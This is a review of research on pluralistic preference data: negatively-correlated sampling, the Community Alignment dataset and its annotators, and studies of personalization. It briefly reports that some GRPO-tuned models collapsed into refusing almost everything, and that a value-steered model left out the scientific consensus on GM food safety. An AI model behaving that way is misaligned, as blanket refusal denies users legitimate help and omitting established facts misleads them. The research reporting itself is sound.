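Developers usually fill a candidate set by temperature sampling, in which every answer is an independent draw. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival answer. If each draw has the same probability p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four draws is

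1 − (1 − p)⁴

which is 15% when p is about 4%. At that rate a developer would need 23 independent draws to reach 60%, and probably more in practice, because p will be close to zero for some prompts. A higher temperature does not reliably help. It makes the choice of words more random, but the values expressed can stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated (NC) sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely. To implement it, they prompted a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and added a formatting instruction. The model writes all four in one reply, so each new answer can depend on the ones before it. Average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. Coverage of secular-rational and self-expression values did not fall. The prompt does not name any of these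 four kinds of values.

For example, when a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers under temperature sampling began "Of course!" and most went on to ask what was on the user's mind. With NC sampling, one answer welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. The models could evidently already express other values. However, Jain and colleagues found that the same kind of general request can produce wrong answers on factual questions.

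### Can a model learn from the candidates?

The next experiment tested whether more varied candidates lead to different models after tuning. Zhang and colleagues took opening prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three versions of the candidate answers:

- independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct
- PRISM's original answers, drawn independently from 21 models
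- NC samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

GPT-4o replaced the annotators, comparing the candidates in pairs and choosing the one that better expressed each of the four values. The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each value using SFT, DPO after SFT, GRPO after SFT, and prompt steering, which involves no training and places ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions. GPT-4o then compared the steered model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 0.5 means no change.

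| Target value | Method and model | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | DPO, 70B | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.816 |
| Survival | DPO, 70B | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.852 |
| Self-expression | DPO, 70B | 0.590 | 0.615 | 0.871 |
| Secular-rational | DPO, 70B | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.640 |
| Secular-rational | GRPO, 70B | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.546 |
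| Traditional | GRPO, 70B | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.794 |
| Survival | Prompt steering, 8B | 0.401 | 0.494 | 0.428 |

Negatively correlated (NC) samples from one model nearly always worked better than independent samples from 21 models. Adding more models helps little if they all tend to give the same kind of answer.

Zhang and colleagues summarize the gains from fine-tuning as a jump from near chance to around 70–90%, but the results vary more than that. For secular-rational values, the six fine-tuned models reached only 0.546 to 0.701 with NC sampling, perhaps because the original models already lean that way and have little room to improve. Independent sampling was not always near chance, and its win rate was 0.676 when DPO steered the 8B model towards self-expression. They also describe NC sampling as an improvement for every method and value, but it did worse than the 21-model data for prompt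 steering of the 8B model towards survival values, where the steered model moved slightly away from the target.

Differences in the KL penalty also complicate the GRPO comparisons. With weak penalties, some models collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers set the penalty separately for each case. It was often 0.4 for independently sampled data and 0.1 or 0.05 for NC data. A stronger penalty keeps the win rate closer to 0.5. The difference in penalties can't account for the whole effect, because NC sampling also did better where the penalties were equal. For the 8B model and traditional values, both single-model datasets had a penalty of 0.1, and the win rate was 0.512 with independent sampling and 0.827 with NC sampling. DPO used the same penalty for all three datasets.

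No human took part in the tuning or scoring. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged whether steering had worked, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's preferences. Zhang and colleagues defend this design by arguing that the judge's errors are the same for all three sources. If a model cannot learn even a consistent judge's preferences from independently sampled candidates, the candidates are the likely problem. This is a good argument for the negative result, but they concede that the evidence for the positive result is weaker because they tested only the Inglehart–Welzel values.

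A model can also have a high win rate without giving users better answers. One test prompt asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. The 70B model steered towards self-expression by DPO on NC data replied from a "Social Justice and Environmental Perspective". Its answer criticized large corporations but left out the scientific consensus that modified food is generally safe. The version trained on independent samples from one model included that consensus. GPT-4o may well pick the first answer under its definition of self-expression, but a person who shares those values might still want to know about safety.

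### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the 21 models. Later studies measure similarity in meaning, style or choice of answer rather than position on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, so they cannot show whether newer models still lean the same way. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that any useful measure of homogeneity must start from the values and context of the people concerned.

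*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users, and reported that different models often give very similar answers to them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. Their reanalysis contradicts the original study's main example, that metaphors about time fall into two clusters. They also object to the study's baseline, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two answers to one question will have a lot in common. Some similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They found that prompting reliably increases measured diversity, which fits the results for NC sampling.

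The objection about baselines applies less to the trend over time, since the prompts stay the same while the models change. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models from different providers over three years of releases, using embeddings to measure the distance between their answers. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The decline appeared in all 1,000 random resamplings of the models, but its size depends on the task.

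*The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how surprising each of 105 models' answers were compared with the rest. Within six major model families, newer releases tended to be more conformist, though the correlation was weak (−0.27). Among Anthropic's Claude models, the surprise score fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model, then rose to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Growing uniformity is therefore not inevitable, although the study cannot separate the effect of a model's generation from that of its size.

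*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers vary less in a fixed format meant for other software than in chat. Measurements from chat alone will therefore overstate the variety in automated surveys and recommendations. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that individual models still keep recognizable habits of style, such as their typical sentence length and how often they refer to themselves as an AI. An annotator could easily see four answers that differ in style but give the same advice.

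## How Community Alignment was built and whom it represents

To build Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues showed NC-sampled answers to people instead of to a judge model. They used a data-labelling company to hire annotators in the five countries of their survey, in two waves from April 10 to May 5 and September 19 to October 7, 2025. The company paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

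### What an annotator did

A new annotator began with ten training conversations. Of the training tasks, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one answer had anything to do with the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two tests had to leave. The annotators trained in groups of 500 from one country and language, and a group could start the real work only after it passed at least 85% of its tests. Annotators also had to explain each choice in writing. Auditors checked the explanations from a random sample of over 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% had to be of medium or high quality. Ten tasks contain about one attention test on average, so the researchers probably learned more about individuals from the audits than from the tests.

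In the main phase, annotators worked through set prompts and then wrote their own. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and at each turn the annotator picked one of four answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the first turn, three answers came from NC sampling and the fourth was the model's default short answer. In later turns, all four came from NC sampling, and the annotator always wrote the prompt. The researchers told the model not to open an answer by naming its perspective, so annotators judged the content without a label.

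Annotators were told to rely only on their personal opinions and ignore what the company or anyone else might value, whereas companies often ask annotators to apply a rubric. When writing their own prompts, they were to raise something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. Auditors continued to check explanations during this phase. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 people for repeated failures, including low-quality explanations, copied text and suspected use of AI.

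The same Llama model wrote the 1,146 set prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other languages. The prompts cover writing, recommendations, planning, life advice, general knowledge and questions about AI itself, partly because preferences in the survey had varied most for such uses. But the researchers told the model to avoid politics, physical and mental health, hate speech, misinformation, and human and civil rights, the subjects on which values may conflict most. Annotators could bring up politics themselves, but the groups of people who judged the same answers did so for the set prompts. The data therefore provides little evidence of how a population divides over a given political question.

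### What the dataset contains

The final version of the dataset has 233,319 comparisons, up from almost 200,000 in Zhang and colleagues' 2025 workshop version. They compare Community Alignment with PRISM and Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
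| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Links choices to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations per person (median) | Not known | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons per person (median) | Not known | 19 | 67 |
| People judging each prompt | One | One | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written explanations | None | One per conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

In each Community Alignment comparison, a person chooses one of four answers, which gives three pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, or about 700,000 pairs in all. The table understates the difference in size between Community Alignment and Anthropic HH because it lists four-way comparisons for the first and pairs for the second.

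When ten people judge the same answers, researchers can see how opinion splits on that prompt and test social choice rules on real votes. (The 2,582 prompts presumably count translations separately, since there were only 1,146 originals.) But ten is still a small sample. If 60% of a population prefers one of two answers, a majority of ten randomly chosen people will prefer the other about one time in six. Shared prompts can also inflate a model's test score. If the same prompt and answers appear in both the training and test data, the model can score well by memorizing which answer was popular.

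Explanations help show whether a choice had anything to do with values, which was often unclear in the YouGov survey. One annotator, for example, liked an answer about children for its measured advice and its point that they develop at different speeds. Having many conversations per person lets researchers learn someone's preferences from some choices and test the result on others, which personalization requires.

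Zhang and colleagues' claims to be first need some qualification, most of which they provide themselves. They call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt, but in a footnote they mention DICES, which has several ratings per conversation and deals only with safety. In the appendix they call it the first multilingual preference dataset, but in the main text they name an earlier one, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish. They also call it the largest open-source preference dataset in the appendix. They mention datasets built from Reddit and StackOverflow but give no sizes for them, so the narrower claim in the main conclusion, that Community Alignment is the largest multilingual preference dataset, is better supported.

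### Whom the annotators represent

The researchers wanted annotators who matched the users of generative AI in each country by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Even a sample that met these targets would have left out people who don't use generative AI. The first wave missed the targets, so the second concentrated on underrepresented groups. The table shows the annotators from both waves.

| Country | Annotators | Men | Aged 55 or over | Secondary education or less | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
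|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 69% | 4% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Brazil | 703 | 56% | 8% | 17% | 36% | 20% |
| United States | 672 | 55% | 12% | 8% | 33% | 17% |
| Italy | 531 | 56% | 9% | 16% | 27% | 9% |
| France | 505 | 50% | 8% | 7% | 26% | 16% |

The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but not everyone it invited did the work. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call. Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. Crowd workers tend to be well educated, and these annotators also had to know English, because the instructions were in English and the auditors needed explanations they could read. Two thirds of the comparisons are in other languages, but they also come from people who know some English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no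 English. The audits may have added to this bias, since someone with weak English can have clear preferences but explain them poorly.

To correct part of the skew, the researchers selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people: 775 in India, 575 in Brazil, 350 in the United States, 290 in Italy and 225 in France. They used an existing algorithm for choosing members of citizens' assemblies. Every age, gender and ethnic group is within five percentage points of its target, except people over 55 in France and Italy, who are within ten. In India, the share of men falls from 69% to 54%. A smaller subset, for research on personalization, contains 1,850 people who each had at least ten conversations.

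The researchers balanced three characteristics, but others remained uneven. In the American subset, only 9% have no more than a secondary education, and left-leaning people outnumber right-leaning ones by 34% to 15%. The researchers recorded political views but did not match on them. The ethnicity categories also differ by country. Where census data was limited or missing, the researchers used substitutes, so the categories are immigrant or non-immigrant in France, and Italian or foreign national in Italy.

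In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the dataset the "most representative" of its kind. Elsewhere they avoid that word for the balanced subsets and stress that nobody should treat these as fully representative samples. The two statements are compatible because earlier datasets set a low standard. For example, 28 people made most of the choices in Anthropic HH.

### What people preferred

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined how the answers in seven preference datasets differ and which differences people like. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

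PRISM's annotators had the same instructions to talk about their values, but the answers they saw differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, the answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. This suggests that NC sampling produced the intended kind of variety on prompts written by people.

People liked only some of this variety. Giving practical steps rather than advice about mindset raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 17 percentage points, and an optimistic tone without criticism raised it by 12. Recommending places off the beaten path lowered it by 7 points, and emphasizing sustainability, which occurred in 13% of the data, lowered it by 34. When a developer asks a model for diverse values, the model may therefore produce stock alternatives that few people want, though these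 averages cannot show whether a minority strongly prefers them.

Movva and colleagues also checked the features against annotators' own explanations for 5,000 pairs of answers. Using a language model as the judge, they found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people gave, even though the autoencoder had no access to the explanations.

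### Whether models can learn individual preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly whether the dataset supports personalization. They separated what people share from what is particular to each person by giving user u the reward

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the embedding of prompt x and answer y, taken from an existing reward model, and V holds a small number of directions in the embedding space. The weights w are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. Setting every δ_u to zero gives a single pooled reward, so comparing the results with and without δ_u shows how much personalization adds.

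They fitted the model to 200 people who used the dataset in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model predicted 64% of held-out preferences correctly, and the new one about 67%. Removing the personal part changed the new model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the personal part didn't help even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs. For 60 people whom the model had not seen before, learning a personal part from five pairs made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared reward alone, and learning from more pairs only matched the shared reward's accuracy.

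The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. For artificial users with built-in differences, a user's own reward predicted their choices about 40 points more accurately than another user's reward did. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker, or that the embeddings may represent them poorly. A third of the held-out preferences remained unexplained, which could reflect inconsistency, individual taste or both. The result therefore doesn't show that people agree, but it does count against the assumption that many choices per person are enough for personalization to work.

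Movva and colleagues got a more favourable result on the same dataset. They learned each annotator's weights on selected subjective features from a few examples, and report that this improved predictions of held-out choices. The difference may be because a model using a short list of readable features is less likely to fit noise. Their approach also lets a developer personalize format, such as paragraphs or bullet points, without personalizing political content.

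Very high accuracy in this area is suspect. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method, added brackets and quotation marks to rejected answers but not to chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Fixing the formatting reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model without personalization.

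### Whether demographics help

A developer who has no record of someone's choices might use age, country or religion instead. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model with eight small add-on modules. For each input, a router activates two of them based on the text and a description of the person. The table shows how often different methods predicted the annotator's choice in Community Alignment.

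| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 31.2% |
| Original model, with the person described in the prompt | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.2% | 49.5% |
| HydraLoRA, with modules that depend on the text alone | 47.9% | 52.8% |
| CuMA | 52.5% | 57.2% |

Telling a model who the person was hardly helped, and any training on the data produced most of the improvement. CuMA scored 4 to 5 points higher than HydraLoRA. A version of CuMA with fewer trainable parameters than HydraLoRA still scored 2 to 3 points higher, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. To test the effect of demographics directly, Sun and colleagues removed them from the router, and accuracy on a different benchmark, made from World Values Survey questions, fell from 50.6% to 47.1%. This is good evidence that demographics matter for survey answers, but they may matter less when people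 choose among chatbot answers.

The tuned models also wrote answers, which GPT-4o judged against those of the original models. After GRPO, CuMA's answers had win rates of 74.5% and 78.2%, compared with 65.2% and 68.5% for full fine-tuning. Five expert annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on 100 examples, but these win rates do not measure whether the people described in the profiles would prefer the answers.

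Research on other kinds of annotation gives mixed results on whether demographic information helps predict people's ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites an experiment in which a fine-tuned Llama model predicted individual ratings better than models given only the text, but the demographic descriptions it received did not explain the improvement. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) revisits an earlier finding that grouping people by one characteristic, such as age, predicted their toxicity ratings no better than random grouping. With the same data, combining characteristics improved predictions substantially. Single labels may hide differences that appear only among, say, older women with little education, but dividing people this finely leaves few annotators in each group.

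Recorded choices are usually better evidence than labels. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, choices can vary within a group, so a system that learns from them does not have to make every group look different.

Even if demographics predict individuals poorly, the mix of annotators can change the average behaviour of a tuned model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models tuned on feedback from different groups. Models tuned on women's feedback were less toxic than those tuned on men's (a pooled effect of −0.035). Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' (0.049), and models tuned on White participants' feedback scored higher than those tuned on Black participants' (0.046). These are average differences between groups, and they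 did not appear in the trait that the feedback had not targeted. Developers still have reason to compare results from the full Community Alignment dataset with results from the balanced subset, especially for India, though neither version balances political views.
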